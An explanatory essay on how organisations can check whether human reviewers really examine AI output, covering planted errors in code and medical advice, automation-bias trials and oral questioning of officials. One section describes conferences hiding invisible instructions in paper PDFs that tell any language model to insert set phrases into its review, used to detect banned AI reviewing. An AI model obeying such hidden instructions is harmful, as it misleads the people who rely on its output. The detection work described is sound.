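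In code, how hard a planted error is to catch depends on the automated tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect. Blatant defects made the visible tests fail, while silent ones passed them and went wrong only in an unusual case or on a less obvious requirement. A company that wants to know whether its engineers read code should plant silent defects, because the tests will expose blatant ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They missed silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault.

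### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

A fault can also be so persuasive that attentive reviewers miss it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

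| Average result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Since half of the second group's cases had sound advice, the fall on the other half was probably larger than these averages. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

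The mammogram experiment in the EDPS paper found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. They knew they were in a study and had nobody to delegate to. An auditor who treated every miss as a skipped review would have wrongly accused most of them.

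Reviewers can also make the AI's mistake without its help, because some cases mislead both people and software. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance.

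An office can't borrow a standard, such as catching 80% of planted errors, from another workplace. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, whereas dermatologists in earlier research relied little on AI of any quality. To set its own standard, the office could give its planted errors to a few experienced officials with plenty of time and no AI assistant. If they catch only six out of ten, the office can't reasonably expect eight from a colleague with thirty cases to finish.

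### Rare errors and announced tests

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see. Airports use fictional threats partly to counter this, because real bombs are so rare that a screener might never see one. At the airport in Buser's study, software added a fictional threat to the images of 2.9% of bags.

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 has a serious error and the employment office plants a fault in one case out of 50. Officials then see a faulty case about once in 48, which will probably help them catch more of the real errors. But the measured catch rate describes officials who are used to finding faults, and it could fall if the tests stopped. Planting faults as rarely as real ones occur would avoid this distortion, but the office would need 10,000 cases to get ten test results.

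Telling people to expect errors has a similar effect. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images with advice from an AI that was wrong about one type of image. On those images, people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors in 13% of cases, compared with 29% for people told nothing. People told that it was right 80% of the time, which means the same thing, made errors in 20%. An office that announces its tests may therefore improve the reviews it is trying to measure. This is a good reason to announce them, provided the office doesn't assume that reviews were equally good before the announcement.

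### Escaped faults and suspicious staff

A fake gun added to an X-ray image exists only on the screen, but a wrong dose planted in a live medical record could reach a nurse before anyone removes it. An organisation that planted 500 faults a year in live work and failed to remove 1% of them would introduce five errors a year. Hospitals should instead test doctors on a separate copy of the record that no other system can read. A software company can plant a fault in a code change that its systems will refuse to merge, even if an engineer approves it.

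Invented cases are safer because there is no patient or job seeker to harm. They are also easier to recognise as fake, since an official who looks up the job seeker will find no earlier contact with the office.

Staff may resent the tests, especially if they are punished for poor scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, while EU rules require extra training for those below a minimum. Training is a better response than punishment to a poor score on a short test. With a pass mark of eight, an office that disciplined everyone who failed would discipline about a third of the reviewers who catch 80% of faults.

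### Hidden instructions in conference papers

Organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 added text to each submitted paper's PDF that was invisible to a human reader and told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all.

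In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers report that they found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers that broke the ban, about 1% of all the conference's reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers because 398 of these people were the designated reviewers for their own submissions. The organisers' first announcement wrongly linked all 506 reviewers to the rejected papers, and they corrected it on 26 March.

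A flag was extremely strong evidence that a reviewer had used a model. The list allows about 14 billion pairs of phrases, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to write the right two by accident. The organisers put the probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review under the ban at 0.0001, and a person checked each flagged review. But a reviewer could have read the paper closely and still pasted in a model's text, and the organisers said they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews.

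The absence of the phrases was much weaker evidence. In the organisers' trials, most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the text or rewrite the output. The method was also public for almost the whole review period. It caught roughly one violation in fifteen, judging by what reviewers admitted in the later anonymous survey.

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in papers to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the phrases meant to expose AI reviews included "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. The computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text after converting a PDF to a Word document. He wrongly assumed that the paper's authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew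 the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper.

Auer also called the method "a trap that presumes bad faith". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI. Office staff would probably react in both ways, since conscientious people may dislike both being under suspicion and doing more work than a colleague who checks nothing.

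### When the assistant catches the fault

Hidden instructions expose careless use of an AI assistant, but ordinary planted errors don't, because the assistant can find an error and the reviewer can report it as their own finding. The best AI system Litvak tested caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak ran them between March and June 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

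The ten-fault test then gives misleading results for officials who copy an assistant's answer without opening the file.

| Who finds the faults | Share of faults caught | Chance of passing with at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A careful official, unaided | 80% | 68% |
| An assistant, whose answer the official copies | 70% | 38% |
| A better assistant, whose answer the official copies | 90% | 93% |

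With the better assistant, officials who never look pass more often than careful officials who work alone. The test still measures how well the official and the assistant catch errors together, but no longer shows what the official contributes.

That is enough if the organisation mainly wants fewer errors. The shop that needs a correct order report has little reason to care whether its engineer or an assistant noticed the missing orders. It should still plant faults of many kinds, because different assistants miss some of the same kinds of fault. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions.

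Assistants can also become less vigilant when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts by looking up figures in company accounts. When the researchers told it that 3% of figures were wrong, although the true share was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Whenever it looked up the line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the draft. An office that tells its assistant how reliable the main AI is could unintentionally make the assistant check less.

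Testing the official and the assistant together is not enough where the law requires a person to take a real part in the decision, as under data-protection law. It is also not enough where the official must notice the assistant's failures or use discretion. For example, planted errors cannot test whether an official gives proper weight to a job seeker's caring duties, because there may be no single right answer.

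An auditor who wants to test the person rather than the assistant could plant faults that assistants tend to miss. This would mean running each candidate fault through the assistants the staff use and keeping only the ones they all miss. The method works until the next model comes out, and it may leave only faults that most people would miss as well. A more lasting solution is to test the person without the assistant.

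### Asking the reviewer

Suppose an official signs a decision letter in the morning. That afternoon, an auditor asks what the official saw in the file and what would have changed their mind. The official answers without the file or an AI assistant. The auditor then asks a question the official can't have prepared for, such as whether a gap of six months instead of two years would have led to a different category.

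Someone who read only the AI-written letter could repeat its reasons, but without knowing the evidence in the file, they would find it harder to explain what would have changed the decision. The auditor should check the answer against the job seeker's documents, since a confident speaker can invent a plausible reply.

Universities have revived oral exams for much the same reason. In their course on AI products at New York University, Ipeirotis and Rizakos found that many students who had submitted well-argued project analyses couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when questioned in class. The two instructors then built an AI examiner that questions students by voice, and used it for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

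The main threat to the reliability of unaided questioning is that different people are asked different questions. *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* (Brownlie, 2026) describes research in Norwegian secondary schools in which the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly fifty. Brownlie recommends agreed prompts for follow-up questions. Auditors could likewise ask every official the same opening questions and a fixed number of follow-ups.

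Grading can also vary. In New York, three AI models marked each transcript on five criteria. Working independently, all three gave the same mark 29% of the time in the first group and 49% in the second. After they had read one another's assessments, agreement rose to 74% and 86%. The earlier figures are a better measure of independent agreement, because the later ones could partly reflect models changing their marks to match the others'. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked the first group's exams, but not in a controlled comparison, so the models' marks could be consistent and still wrong.

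Longer conversations weren't a sign of better understanding. In the first group, the shortest exam lasted 9 minutes and had the highest score, 19 out of 20, while the longest lasted 41 minutes and had a score of 12.

Oral exams take a lot of staff time. Tan's *Talk Isn't Cheap* describes 20-minute interviews with 60 undergraduates at Newcastle University. With two markers present and another 20 minutes per student for feedback and moderation, the interviews took 80 staff hours. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for their first group. AI grading cost $10.30, plus $99 a month for a voice subscription. Oversight interviews can be much shorter. If an auditor spends five minutes with an official on each of 15 cases a week, the interviews take two and a half hours of their combined time.

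An AI interviewer would be even cheaper, but the one in New York interrupted students who had paused to think. It also asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. A program that rejected such turns reduced this to 11%.

Fairness is the more serious concern if someone's job depends on the result. In the first New York group, 83% of the students who answered a survey found the exam more stressful than a written one, and only 33% considered the examiner fair. After improvements, 63% found it more stressful and 56% considered the examiner fair. One student said that knowing the material was less difficult than expressing it in English under pressure. Brownlie warns that someone who wrote every word of an assignment may freeze when questioned, while someone else may recite answers rehearsed with AI.

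An office can allow for this by giving officials time to think or letting them write their answers at a supervised desk. Tan's students could bring a page of notes, but the assistant might have written an official's notes. The International Center for Academic Integrity warns that wearable AI devices now threaten oral exams, so keeping the assistant out may also become harder. An in-person interview is safer than a video call unless the official is wearing such a device.

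### Forgetting a case or never reading it

An official who can't answer questions about a case may have read the file and forgotten it. Suppose officials give a good answer about 70% of the cases they reviewed and 10% of those they skipped. A poor answer is then three times as likely after a skipped review (90% against 30%). An auditor who initially saw a 50% chance that the official had skipped the review would raise it to 75% after a poor answer. That may justify asking about another case, but not accusing the official.

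If the answers are independent, poor answers about five cases are much stronger evidence against the reviewer, because multiplying the ratios gives 243 to 1. But someone with a bad memory may do poorly on all five after five honest reviews.

The auditor can test whether forgetting explains the official's poor answers by watching the same official review a few other cases, then asking the same questions after the same delay. If the official forgets those cases too, poor memory is a good explanation. If the official remembers them well but knows nothing about the unobserved ones, a skipped review is more likely. The comparison is imperfect because people may pay more attention when watched.

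It also helps to hand back the job seeker's original documents, without the letter or the recommendation, and ask the official to find what the decision depended on. An official who has read the file may recognise the employment certificate and go straight to it, even if they couldn't remember its date, while one who has never opened the file has to start from the beginning.

Auditors should ask officials about the case rather than about how carefully they checked it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked scientists to recall how they had checked AI-written code, and warns that some may have left out checks they did while others may have claimed too many to look careful. An official asked "Did you check the dates?" could misreport in the same ways, but the auditor can compare the answer to "Why did this person stop working?" with the file.

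The auditor should question the official on the same day the official handles the case, because after a week even a careful official may have confused it with others. The auditor should also give no warning about which case it will be, because an official with an hour's notice could use the time to read the file for the first time.
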